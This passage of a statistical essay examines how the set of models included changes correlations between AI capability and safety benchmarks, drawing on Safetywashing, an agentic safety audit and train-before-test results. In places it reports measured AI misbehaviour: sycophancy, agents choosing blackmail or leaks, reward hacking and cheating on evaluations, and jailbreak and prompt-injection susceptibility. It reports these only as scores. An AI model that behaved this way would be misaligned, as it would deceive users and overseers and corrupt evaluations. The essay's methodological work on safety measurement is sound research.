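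A single overall score works badly in such a subset. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks correlate at r, no positively weighted sum of them can have a correlation above √[(1 + r)/2] with both. At r = 0.50 the limit is 0.87, and at −0.64 it is 0.42. The general factor summarises the whole leaderboard fairly well, but a user could learn little from it about how these 188 models compare on mathematics and story reasoning.

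### Windows sorted by average score

Sha and Zhao also sorted all 4,576 models by average score and computed effective dimensionality in a sliding window of 500 models. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose again to 2.52 among the strongest. When they compared the upper-middle and strongest groups directly, the difference was 1.08, with an interval of 0.81 to 1.35, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that the top models reflect different training priorities, such as reasoning, knowledge or following instructions.

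The first window, which contains the weakest models, has the highest dimensionality. It would have the lowest if weak models' scores were more correlated across benchmarks than those of other models, so the result does not fit a simple account in which weak models create the factor and strong ones lack it. Random guessing would produce this pattern, because it makes scores on different benchmarks independent.

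Weak models inflate a pooled correlation because they score far below the rest, and a window that contains only weak models excludes that gap. To measure the gap's effect, an analyst would have to remove the weakest models and recompute the correlation for the others.

Sorting models into windows by their average score also causes a problem, because it removes the variation that the benchmarks share. If all six benchmarks correlated at 0.7 and the scores followed a bell curve, the effective dimensionality would be 1.7 in the full population but about 5 or 6 in every window of 500. The reported values for the windows are far lower, so something other than a simple general factor must dominate inside them.

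Effective dimensionality cannot show whether that something is agreement or a trade-off. For standardised scores it equals

m / [1 + (m − 1) × average of r²]

and squaring removes the sign of every correlation. Six benchmarks that all correlate at +0.8 have an effective dimensionality of 1.43. So do six benchmarks that form two groups of three, with correlations of +0.8 inside each group and −0.8 between them. In the first case one general ability separates the models, and in the second every gain on one group of benchmarks comes with a loss on the other.

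Sha and Zhao interpret the low value in the upper middle as stronger positive correlation. They found an even steeper decline after rescaling the benchmarks to equal variance within each window, so a change in the spread of individual benchmarks cannot alone explain it. But a trade-off between benchmarks seems at least as likely, since the six scores cannot all rise together among models with nearly the same average. Near-copies would strengthen the effect, because scores in a window filled with variants of two base models would vary mainly along one line, from the strengths of the first to the strengths of the second.

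In their BenchBench experiments, Perlitz and colleagues used a measure that keeps the sign of the correlation and found the least agreement in the middle of the ranking. Their benchmarks and models were different, but the result fits a trade-off better than a stronger general factor. Repeating the window analysis with models sorted by size or release date, and publishing the correlations themselves, would settle the matter.

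Another comparison by Sha and Zhao shows that a benchmark's ceiling can look like a change in structure. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs, effective dimensionality fell by 28% as the average success rate rose from 25% to 66%. The trend disappeared on the 70 tasks whose variance had stayed about the same. Adding one randomly chosen early agent to the late group raised the dimensionality in 86% of trials. An older system can therefore also weaken a dominant component if it succeeds on different tasks from the newer ones.

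### Ability and correlation in people

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people. In 1927 Spearman reported that the average correlation between mental tests was about 0.78 among children of low ability and 0.47 among other children. The claim that abilities are more closely related at low levels is now known as Spearman's *law of diminishing returns*. One possible reason is that a severe general limitation lowers performance on every test, while people without one can develop different strengths.

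The evidence is mixed. *Are Correlations between Cognitive Abilities Highest in Low-IQ Groups during Childhood?* (Facon, 2004) did not find the predicted pattern in children. Researchers who test the law also face the problem of sorted windows if they divide people by IQ and then correlate the tests that make up the IQ score.

If the law held for AI models, the general factor would be strong among weak models and weaker among strong ones. Krakauer's last two periods fit this pattern, though they include very few models. The weakest window on the leaderboard doesn't fit, because agreement there is low. A floor effect may explain this. Children of low ability usually score above chance on tests designed for their range, whereas small models often take tests written to challenge much larger ones. Without easier tests for the small models, their low agreement can't count as evidence against the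 law.

### What is left after the first component

Epoch AI's median rank correlation of 0.73 comes from benchmarks that share at least five models with every other benchmark in the set. With only five models in common, a rank correlation near zero has a standard error of 0.5, so estimates for individual pairs can be far off. Epoch AI's page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. It gives the median correlation as 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them, but its description of the method reverses the two figures. One would expect the higher figure to be the one within categories, but the page does not establish which version is correct.

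The range of release dates affects this figure, and Epoch AI's separate principal component analysis illustrates how much the choice of data matters. If 15 benchmarks all correlated at 0.73, the first component would explain 75% of the variance. In Epoch AI's analysis, it explained only about half. That analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models. The newer benchmarks, different models and estimated scores may all have contributed to the lower share.

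The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weight to tests in which an agent operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models at the positive end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the negative end all came from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence that abilities improve separately, depending on what each developer works on. Epoch AI arrived at this interpretation after seeing the results, so a fresh set of models would be a better test.

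Krakauer also looked for specialised abilities beneath the general factor. Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with the ten averaging −0.24. Krakauer reads this as evidence that the general factor masks opposing groups of skills. But the calculation produces negative correlations by itself. If the component weights all m benchmarks equally, the remaining parts of each model's scores add up to zero. If those parts also have equal variances, their correlations must average −1/(m − 1), which is −0.25 for five benchmarks.

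The scores adjusted for release date are better evidence, because that adjustment does not force any correlation to be negative. School arithmetic and programming correlated at 0.90, and competition mathematics and graduate-level science at 0.86, while arithmetic and science correlated at only 0.47. These correlations suggest two groups of related skills within a set of benchmarks that all correlate positively, though the grouping is tentative with only 19 models.

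### Unequal preparation

Strong models might also rank differently across benchmarks because their developers prepared them for different tests. A model that has seen many questions in a benchmark's format can outscore a more capable model that has seen few. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this by giving 61 models the same preparation for each of 24 benchmarks. They trained a copy of each model on each benchmark's practice questions before testing it.

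Agreement between benchmarks rose for 274 of the 276 pairs, and the average Kendall coefficient went from 0.52 to 0.76. The first-component share rose from 70% to 86%. The question-answering benchmark NQ-Open had looked like an outlier because its average agreement with the others was 0.23, but this rose to 0.74 after training.

The same 61 models appear in both comparisons, so a change in the set of models cannot explain the rise. Some of the rise might have come from the weakest models moving off the floor. The set includes small models such as GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, and the weakest may have scored near chance until they were trained on the task, when their scores would have begun to reflect real differences between them. The choice of benchmarks may also have contributed, because Zhang and colleagues excluded six for problems such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve.

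A separate analysis of the 26 Qwen models excludes GPT-2 and Pythia. The first-component share was 74% before training and 93% after, both higher than for the full set. Dropping the weakest families did not weaken the factor here, although the remaining models still ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Models from one developer also tend to be trained more similarly, so this subset reduced the differences in preparation that Zhang and colleagues blame for disagreement.

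Training seems to bring out something closely related to scale. The first component after training rose with the computing power used to build the model. Among models without instruction training, ranking them by how well they predicted ordinary text before any preparation gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their benchmark scores afterwards, with an average Kendall coefficient of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average was 0.51.

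If unequal preparation explains most of the disagreement between benchmarks, strong models could share a common underlying ability even when the first component's share is low, because their scores would also reflect what each developer chose to practise. That common ability would matter to someone choosing a model to train further, while someone who plans to use a model as it is would care about its scores, including the effects of practice. It is unknown whether equal preparation would make benchmarks agree about the strongest models, because the experiment stops at 14 billion parameters and many commercial developers do not let outsiders train their models in this way.

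## Published correlations between safety benchmarks and capability

Because capability benchmarks share a large first component, an analyst can reduce them to one capabilities score and check how closely a safety benchmark follows it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues did this for dozens of safety benchmarks and concluded that around half largely track capability. Some of the models they used were very weak. In their July 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues used stronger models and different benchmarks, and several of their correlations changed a great deal as they added models.

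### How Safetywashing measured capability

1. Ren and colleagues collected scores for 26 chat models and 27 base models (models that developers have not yet tuned for conversation) on twelve capability benchmarks. These covered common sense, general knowledge, medicine, logic, mathematics, word prediction and mixed reasoning.
2. They rescaled each benchmark and extracted the first principal component, separately for chat and base models. Its share was 70.8% for chat models and 78.3% for base models.
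3. Each model's value on that component became its capabilities score. Among chat models, the scores ran from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B down to −7.56 for Qwen1.5-0.5B.
4. They ran the same models on the safety benchmarks and reversed some of the scores, so that a higher score always meant a safer model.
5. They computed the Spearman correlation between each safety benchmark and the capabilities score.

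They also correlated each safety benchmark with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. This is barely a separate test, because training compute and the capabilities score rank the models in almost the same order. Among base models, the rank correlation between the two is 0.965.

Ren and colleagues included only open models in their main analysis, because some of the tests need probabilities that are not available for closed models. In an appendix, they added GPT-4o, using ten of the twelve capability benchmarks, and found a clear gap between it and the best open model. They did not recompute the safety correlations with GPT-4o included.

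The paper prints correlations as percentages, so its 82.2% for ETHICS appears here as 0.822.

| Benchmark | A higher score means that the model | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long passages | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.822 | 0.703 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 | 0.697 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people would prefer | 0.787 | 0.642 |
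| GPQA | answers graduate-level science questions | 0.777 | 0.804 |
| CrowS-Pairs | shows less stereotyping | 0.285 | −0.316 |
| GCG jailbreaks | resists suffixes found by automated search | −0.284 | −0.615 |
| Human jailbreaks | resists prompts written by people | −0.314 | −0.792 |
| TAP jailbreaks | resists prompts written by another model | −0.428 | −0.787 |
| MACHIAVELLI | causes less harm to others in text adventures | −0.499 | −0.483 |
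| Sycophancy | does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 | −0.656 |
| WMDP | knows less that would help build weapons | −0.886 | −0.906 |

Some of these results are unsurprising given what the benchmarks measure. QuALITY and GPQA test reading and science, and count as safety benchmarks only because researchers use them in experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. WMDP is a knowledge test with its score reversed, so its strong negative correlation with capability is expected.

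The results for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are more informative, since researchers often cite such benchmarks as evidence about a model's values or honesty. Ren and colleagues suggest distinguishing tests of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, from tests of how models tend to behave, such as MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test. In their data, scores on the knowledge test rise with capability, while scores on the behaviour tests fall. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation each time.

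### Comparisons across the same models

Ren and colleagues judge whether a correlation is high by comparing it with two others. One is 0.815, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests. The other is 0.675, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks across the chat models in their study. They call correlations below 0.40 low.

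The SAT figure comes from students, and the spread of ability among students can't be compared directly with the spread among AI models. The figure of 0.675 is a better comparison because it comes from the same models as the safety correlations. The safety correlations can also be compared with each capability benchmark's correlation with the capabilities score. Among chat models, this ranges from 0.615 for MATH to 0.897 for MedQA, a set of medical questions. TruthfulQA, at 0.812, correlates more strongly with the capabilities score than do four of the twelve benchmarks used to calculate that score, including GSM8K (0.807) and BBH (0.802). So TruthfulQA ranks these 26 models much as a capability benchmark does. A wide range of ability among the models raises all of these correlations, so it does not by itself explain why TruthfulQA's is as high as the others.

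The cut-off of 0.40 has no such protection. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.68, so a benchmark at the cut-off could be almost unrelated to capability, or as closely related to it as capability benchmarks are to each other.

The cleanest comparison in the paper is between two measures of calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. Ren and colleagues measured calibration on MMLU with the Brier score and the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, reversed both so that higher means better, and correlated each with MMLU accuracy. For chat models, the correlation was 0.955 with the Brier score and 0.201 with the RMS calibration error. For base models, the correlations were 0.986 and 0.025.

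The explanation is algebraic. The Brier score measures the squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, and it splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error² + average of p(1 − p)

where p is the model's actual accuracy at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says 60%, while another is right 90% of the time and always says 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero. The second part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the second gets a much better Brier score just for being more accurate. The RMS calibration error leaves this part out. The same models gave the same answers in both cases, so the choice of models cannot account for the gap between 0.955 and 0.201.

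AdvGLUE, a version of the GLUE language tests with typos, reworded sentences and other changes meant to make models answer wrongly, did poorly in a similar comparison. Its capabilities correlation was 0.655, compared with 0.617 for the corresponding unaltered GLUE tasks, so the adversarial changes did not separate robustness from capability.

### The same models before and after chat training

The chat list contains a tuned version of every base model except Yi 9B, so comparing the two lists shows how correlations change when the training differs but the models are nearly the same. Ren and colleagues say that their analysis generally does not change markedly with base models, which is true of many benchmarks but not of the jailbreak tests. For human-written jailbreak prompts, the correlation is −0.792 among base models and −0.314 among chat models.

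Under the range-restriction formula, a narrower range would explain that difference only if the chat models' capabilities were about a quarter as spread out as the base models'. Chat training is very unlikely to make models that similar. More plausibly, the difference arises because base models have had little or no training to refuse. The test counts every failed attack as safe, so a base model's score depends mostly on whether it can write the harmful text, which strong base models can do and weak ones often can't. Chat training adds refusals, and some developers train for them harder than others do, so chat models' scores follow capability less closely.

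Some of the remaining −0.314 could still come from inability among the smallest chat models. The sycophancy result might have a similar cause, since a model has to work out what the user wants to hear before it can flatter them, and very weak models that can't do this would appear less sycophantic. The sycophancy correlation of about −0.66 is nearly the same with and without chat training, which is consistent with this explanation but also with more capable models really being more likely to agree with users.

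### How much the weakest models contribute

The remaining figures in this part are new calculations from the capabilities scores that Ren and colleagues published.

The capabilities scores average zero, so a model's squared score shows how much it adds to the spread. The squares for the 26 chat models add up to 229.8. The five weakest models (Qwen1.5-4B, Falcon 7B, Gemma-1.1 2B, Qwen1.5-1.8B and Qwen1.5-0.5B) account for 119.8, or 52%, of that total, and Qwen1.5-0.5B alone accounts for a quarter. The five weakest base models are the same five before tuning, and they also account for 52% of the base models' total.

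The next table shows the correlations that the Case 2 formula predicts in narrower populations for a safety benchmark whose correlation with the capabilities score is 0.80. These predictions assume that the slope and residual spread are the same at every level of capability. The last column applies the formula to ranks because the published correlations are rank correlations.

| Chat models kept | Standard deviation of capabilities score | Expected correlation (scores) | Expected correlation (ranks) |
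|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 2.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All but Qwen1.5-0.5B | 2.61 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All but the five weakest | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| The 13 most capable | 1.38 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Using ranks makes the very weakest models matter less, but offers almost no protection when an analyst drops half the population.

The same formula, applied to ranks, gives expected values for the published correlations:

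| Benchmark | Published, 26 chat models | Expected without the five weakest | Expected among the top 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| TAP jailbreaks | −0.43 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.59 | −0.41 |

If the relationships are the same throughout the range, leaving out the weaker half of the models would lower the correlations, but any benchmark that starts above about 0.66 would stay above the 0.40 cut-off. These include ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench, so the range of models would not by itself change the verdict on the benchmarks with the highest correlations.

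These predictions show how sensitive a correlation is to the range of models, but they do not recompute the safety correlations. That would require each model's score on each safety benchmark, and the paper's tables give only the correlations. The real figures for the stronger half could be quite different from the predictions, because a rank correlation gives little information about which part of the range produces it.

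If all 13 of the stronger models scored above all 13 of the weaker ones on a safety benchmark, but capability made no difference to scores within either half, the rank correlation across the 26 models would still be 0.75. If the halves separated this completely on TruthfulQA, its published correlation of 0.812 would imply an average correlation of only 0.24 within each half, compared with the 0.57 expected from a steady relationship across all 26 models.

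Five weak models can produce a sizeable correlation too. If the five weakest took the bottom five places on a safety benchmark, and capability otherwise made no difference, the rank correlation would be 0.47, which is above the 0.40 cut-off. If they took the top five places instead, it would be −0.47, which is stronger than any of the three jailbreak correlations for chat models. So those correlations could come entirely from a few models that are too weak to do what an attacker asks.

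Ren and colleagues chose a varied set of models to avoid tilting the results towards one architecture, but the bottom of their range still depends heavily on one developer, since three of the five weakest models are Qwen models. The Qwen1.5 series makes up eight of the 26 chat models and supplies 45% of the sum of squares, because it runs from seventh place to last. Leaving out all eight would narrow the range, which by itself should lower a correlation of 0.80 to about 0.75. A larger drop would suggest that the series follows a different pattern from the other models.

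Model size and capability can be used to test whether weak models inflate correlations, because all the data are available. The rank correlation between parameter count and capabilities score is 0.92 across the 27 base models, but 0.39 among the ten most capable. (For mixture models, which use only part of their network at a time, this counts all the parameters.) Llama-3 70B ranks first on capability with less than half the parameters of Falcon 180B, which ranks fifth. Yi 34B, the smallest of the ten, ranks sixth.

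Range restriction explains part of that fall. Applied to ranks, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.67 for the top ten. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.39, but with only ten models its interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.82, so chance could account for the rest of the fall. Size tracks capability closely across the whole list but is a poor guide for choosing among the top ten.

### What changed when the audit added models

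Wang and colleagues studied a different kind of safety benchmark. Most of their benchmarks measure what a model does as an agent, and one, R-Judge, measures whether it recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. They measured capability by averaging each model's standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA. They ran both tests themselves under fixed conditions, with the same 500 MMLU questions for every model.

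The audit's models were also much stronger as a group than those in *Safetywashing*. Llama-3.1-8B has the second-lowest GPQA score of the 18 audited models that completed all three main benchmarks. Its close predecessor, Llama-3 8B, ranked tenth of 26 in *Safetywashing*. The audit's weakest models would therefore probably have ranked in the upper half there, and the audit included no model as weak as Qwen1.5-0.5B.

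The audit grew in stages, and five of its correlations appear in the paper for both a smaller and a larger set of models:

| Correlation | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20) |
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7) | +0.02 (18) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail or leaks, adjusted for capability | +0.41 (18) | +0.23 (25) |
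| Capability and resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21) | +0.34 (41) |

Four of the five correlations moved towards zero. This is common when researchers follow up their most striking early results, because a strong correlation in a small sample is often partly due to chance.

**Range.** A change in the range of models can explain very little of these movements. Adding models to a set can reduce its standard deviation only so far, because the original models are still there with all their differences. Going from nine models to 20 can shrink it to no less than √(9/20) = 0.67 of what it was, and only if every new model sits exactly at the old average. By the Case 2 formula, that would lower a correlation of 0.85 to 0.73, nowhere near 0.16. Going from 21 models to 40 could weaken −0.44 to −0.33 at most, compared with the −0.16 that Wang and colleagues found. (The formula is only a rough guide here,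 because the audit reports rank correlations.)

A change in range also can't explain the shift from −0.64 to +0.02, because widening or narrowing the range along a single line never changes a correlation's sign. Either the 11 extra models followed a different pattern from the first seven, or the pattern in the first seven was spurious. Wang and colleagues do not identify those seven, so nobody can check whether the added models were weaker or stronger.

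Chance alone could explain the change in correlation from −0.64 to +0.02, because with seven models the confidence interval around −0.64 runs from about −0.94 to +0.22.

Chance can also explain the change in the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks, since the interval for that change includes zero. The correlation was +0.54 among the first six models added, +0.01 among the next 13, and +0.07 among all 19, which shows how unstable correlations are in small sets of models. An analyst who had stopped after the first six could have reported that the relationship reverses among newer models.

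The fall from 0.85 to 0.16 is harder to attribute to chance. The intervals overlap only slightly, running from about 0.43 to 0.97 for nine models and from −0.30 to 0.56 for 20 models. If the true rank correlation were 0.16, fewer than one in a hundred random sets of nine models would give 0.85 or higher. The first nine may have differed systematically, for example by coming from fewer developers. The measure of capability may also have changed, because Wang and colleagues replaced developers' reported MMLU and GPQA scores with their own measurements partway through the project.

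That replacement can change a correlation considerably. Across the 18 models in their main table, R-Judge specificity has a rank correlation of 0.48 with the GPQA scores that developers reported, but the correlation is 0.07 with the scores that Wang and colleagues measured themselves on 20 models. The two sets of models differ slightly, so the source of the GPQA scores may not explain the whole gap.

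Having too few questions per benchmark is unlikely to explain any of this. When Wang and colleagues randomly split the questions of each large benchmark in half, the models ranked almost identically on the two halves. Agreement between the halves was at least 0.96 after correction for their shorter length. The exception is the test of blackmail and leaks, where agreement between the two scenarios was 0.70.

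### Differences between developers

In the audit, a model's safety was often more closely related to its developer than to its capability. Wang and colleagues first removed the part of each safety ranking that capability could predict, then measured how much of the remaining variation was between developers rather than among models from the same developer. For developers with at least three models, differences between developers accounted for 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail or leaks and 57% in resisting jailbreaks, after an adjustment for the number of developers. For example, among three models with similar capability scores, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

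These differences can hide relationships inside each developer's range, which may be why the within-family correlations average close to zero (−0.14 and +0.26) while individual developers have strongly positive or negative ones. The 18-model table in the audit contains a striking case, which Wang and colleagues do not discuss. Across all 18 models, GPQA and AgentHarm safety have a rank correlation of only 0.11. But the six OpenAI models fall in exactly the same order on both:

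| OpenAI model | GPQA, as reported by the developer | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.0 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50.3 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 0.31 |

Six models would be in perfect order by chance, in either direction, once in 360 times. Meta's three models are in the opposite order, with Llama-3.1-8B the weakest and safest, but three models would be in perfect order by chance one time in three. A search for patterns in a table this size will find some, so the OpenAI result needs checking on other models. It does show that a pooled correlation can be near zero even when there is a close relationship among one developer's models.

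The mix of developers does not explain why the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when more models were added. Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the enlarged population, each with the same number of models per developer as the original 21. The median correlation was −0.17, close to the −0.16 for the whole enlarged population. Newer models may behave differently from older ones by the same developers, or the original −0.44 may have been partly due to chance.

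One contrast in the audit is robust because it compares two outcomes on the same 20 models. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail or leaks. The difference is 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48, and it stayed at or above 0.90 when Wang and colleagues left out any single model or developer. In this population, more capable models did better on the customer-service tasks but were no better at avoiding blackmail or leaks. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the task-success test on the enlarged population, so it is unknown whether the contrast would be as large there.

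### Dropping the weaker models from the audit

Unlike *Safetywashing*, the audit publishes each model's safety scores, so the correlations can be recalculated without the weaker models. The table below shows newly calculated rank correlations between developers' reported GPQA scores and four safety measures. The middle column covers only the 14 models that scored above 40% on GPQA, and the last covers only the top nine.

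| Safety measure | All 18 | Top 14 | Top 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| R-Judge specificity | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| InjecAgent robustness | 0.29 | −0.06 | −0.32 |
| AgentHarm safety | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

If capability and safety had the same relationship across the whole range of models, every correlation would shrink towards zero from left to right. For balanced accuracy, range restriction would reduce the correlation to about 0.47 among the top 14 models and 0.33 among the top nine. The actual values are 0.36, which is lower than expected, and 0.52, which is higher, but chance could easily produce differences of this size.

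By contrast, weak models lower the correlation between AgentHarm safety and capability. Two of the four models removed first, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude-3-Haiku, have the highest AgentHarm safety scores in the table. This is expected on a benchmark that counts failed attempts at harm as safe, although Llama-3.1-8B's score is probably due more to frequent refusals than to failures. On InjecAgent, the weak models raise the correlation. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo are among the least robust models, and the positive correlation disappears without the bottom four.

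The table shows that removing weak models from a real set of safety scores can raise, lower or reverse a correlation, depending on the benchmark. It doesn't establish the true correlations among strong models. The cut-offs were chosen after looking at the scores, and a correlation of 0.72 across nine models has a confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.94. Five of those nine are OpenAI models, which were already in perfect order, so the 0.72 may mostly reflect one developer's models.

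The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. The high correlations in *Safetywashing* come mainly from tests of knowledge, reading and answer quality. Ren and colleagues also found weak or negative correlations on tests of behaviour. R-Judge is the benchmark in the audit most like a knowledge test, because the model judges a written record and takes no action. Its balanced accuracy also rises with capability more clearly than any other safety measure in the audit except F1, which partly rewards models for calling everything unsafe.

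The jailbreak results differ more. All three jailbreak correlations for chat models in *Safetywashing* are negative, while the audit found +0.08 and then +0.34. The audit used different attacks, a grader that scores how harmful each answer is, and newer, stronger models. Because of these differences, the contrast is not good evidence that the correlation has changed over time.

### Safety scores for current models

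Models from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026, but newer safety scores are starting to appear in large numbers. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that covers 78 models and 17 benchmarks, though not every model has a score on every benchmark. The tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models, and the test of reward hacking, which measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, covers 20.

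The reward-hacking scores differ greatly and cluster by developer. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven best scores, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from the same developer can also differ widely. Gray Swan reports 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

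These few scores are the best results, the worst results and the newest releases, so a correlation computed from them would exaggerate any relationship, just as comparing only the top and bottom of a school class would. A correlation across all 20 models would be useful but imprecise. A correlation of 0.40, for example, would have a confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.72, and accounting for clustering by developer would widen it further. The 54 models in the misuse tests would give a much more precise estimate.

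Correlating cheating with capability also raises a problem that the older studies did not face, because cheating can raise a model's capability score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its own capability evaluations. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may seem to have solved a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. Cheating and measured capability could therefore correlate even if more capable models were no more inclined to cheat. To avoid this, an analyst would need capability scores from tests where the graders had checked for cheating.

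## Which models to include and what to report

Sha and Zhao are right that the choice of models should follow from the question. They tell anyone choosing among models of 14 to 35 billion parameters to expect higher MATH scores to go with lower MuSR scores, but tell anyone considering a move from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion one to expect both scores to rise. The first piece of advice is shaky because it rests on their selected group of 188 models.

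### Three questions and the models they need

A research funder might ask whether a safety problem will shrink as models improve. That question concerns large changes in capability, so the population has to include models that differ widely in capability. Weak models belong in it if they score above the floor and their safety scores reflect more than inability. The analyst also has to check that the trend continues among the most capable models. If safety rises steeply from small models to medium ones and then levels off, the correlation across all of them will be high, but a forecast that safety will keep rising with capability will be wrong.

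A company choosing a model to deploy needs to know whether the benchmark separates the models available now, so only those models matter, and the correlation with capability matters less. The company should first check that the models' scores differ by more than measurement error. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* dropped four benchmarks because the best model barely beat the median one. A benchmark that separates a wide range of models can still fail to separate current ones. It can also fail because too many models get full marks, as when 11 of the 22 models that Wang and colleagues tested refused every request under one well-known jailbreak.

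To conclude that one trait lies behind all the scores, researchers need to find the same structure in several populations of models that differ in size, date and developer. The loadings can differ between populations even if the structure is the same, because a benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor and shrinks when the range of models narrows. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.95 and 0.70 in a wide population, the Case 2 formula predicts 0.84 and 0.44 in a population with half the spread. Finding those values would be evidence for the same structure, but finding them swapped between the two benchmarks would be evidence against it.

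Small populations can also make the structure look simpler than it is. When Sha and Zhao cut the population for BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 153 models to ten, its effective dimensionality fell from 29 to 7. Ten models can show at most nine dimensions, so most of that fall was unavoidable. They also split the models at random into halves and compared the components. The first component matched well across halves (0.86) and the second fairly well (0.69), but from the third onwards the match was below 0.5. An analyst who interprets a third or fourth component may therefore be describing a pattern specific to that set of models.

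*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes that researchers first state which capabilities should be related, then check the correlations against that theory. For example, reasoning scores should correlate with working memory scores but not with social intelligence scores. But nearly all capability benchmarks correlate when the models range from tiny ones to flagships, so reasoning and social intelligence scores would correlate whatever the benchmarks measured. Testing whether two capabilities are unrelated makes sense only among models of similar overall ability.

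*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that, excluding summarization, benchmarks of one capability correlated as strongly with benchmarks of other capabilities as with each other. The difference between the two average correlations was −0.01 among models released before October 2024 and 0.00 among later ones. A general factor would produce this result in both populations. However, both include very small models, and Kearns found that the dominant factor in such data is mostly a proxy for model size. A third population, of models close to one another in size, would therefore be a harder test.

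| Question | Models to include | Main figures | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the problem shrink as models improve? | A wide range, above the floor | Slope and residual spread | Does the slope hold among the strongest models? |
| Does the benchmark separate the models on offer? | Current models only | Differences between models, with their errors | Are many models tied at the top? |
| Is there one underlying trait? | Several populations that differ in size, date and developer | Loadings in each population | Do the loadings change only as the range predicts? |

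### For and against a wide range

The best argument for including old and small models is that the slope can't be estimated precisely without them. With 16 models, a residual spread of 7 points and a standard deviation of 20 points in capability, the slope has a standard error of about 0.09. If all 16 are current flagships, with a standard deviation of 7 points in capability, the standard error is 0.25. Reducing it to 0.09 would take about 130 flagships. A funder also has to plan for models that may differ from today's by as much as today's differ from those of 2023, and this year's releases differ too little to show the effect of such a change.

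This argument assumes that old and new models follow the same line. If they don't, the slope is a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. For example, Safetywashing reports that TruthfulQA appeared to be less correlated with scale among weaker models than among stronger ones. It is sensible to keep the wide range but report the slope for the stronger models separately.

People who prefer a narrow population of models can point out that nobody today is choosing between GPT-2 and a flagship, and that results for old models are easily turned into claims about current ones. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models evaluated in academic papers with the best one available at the time. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about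 4 points a year. The median gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated their test dates, so the use of estimated dates for the others may account for part of the overall gap. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

But small samples, measurement error and differences between developers distort correlations most when the population is narrow. A low correlation among eight flagships is therefore weak evidence that a safety benchmark measures something separate from capability. The correlation will also change if developers hold back capable models that fail their safety tests, because the released models will then differ less in safety than the models developers have built.

 

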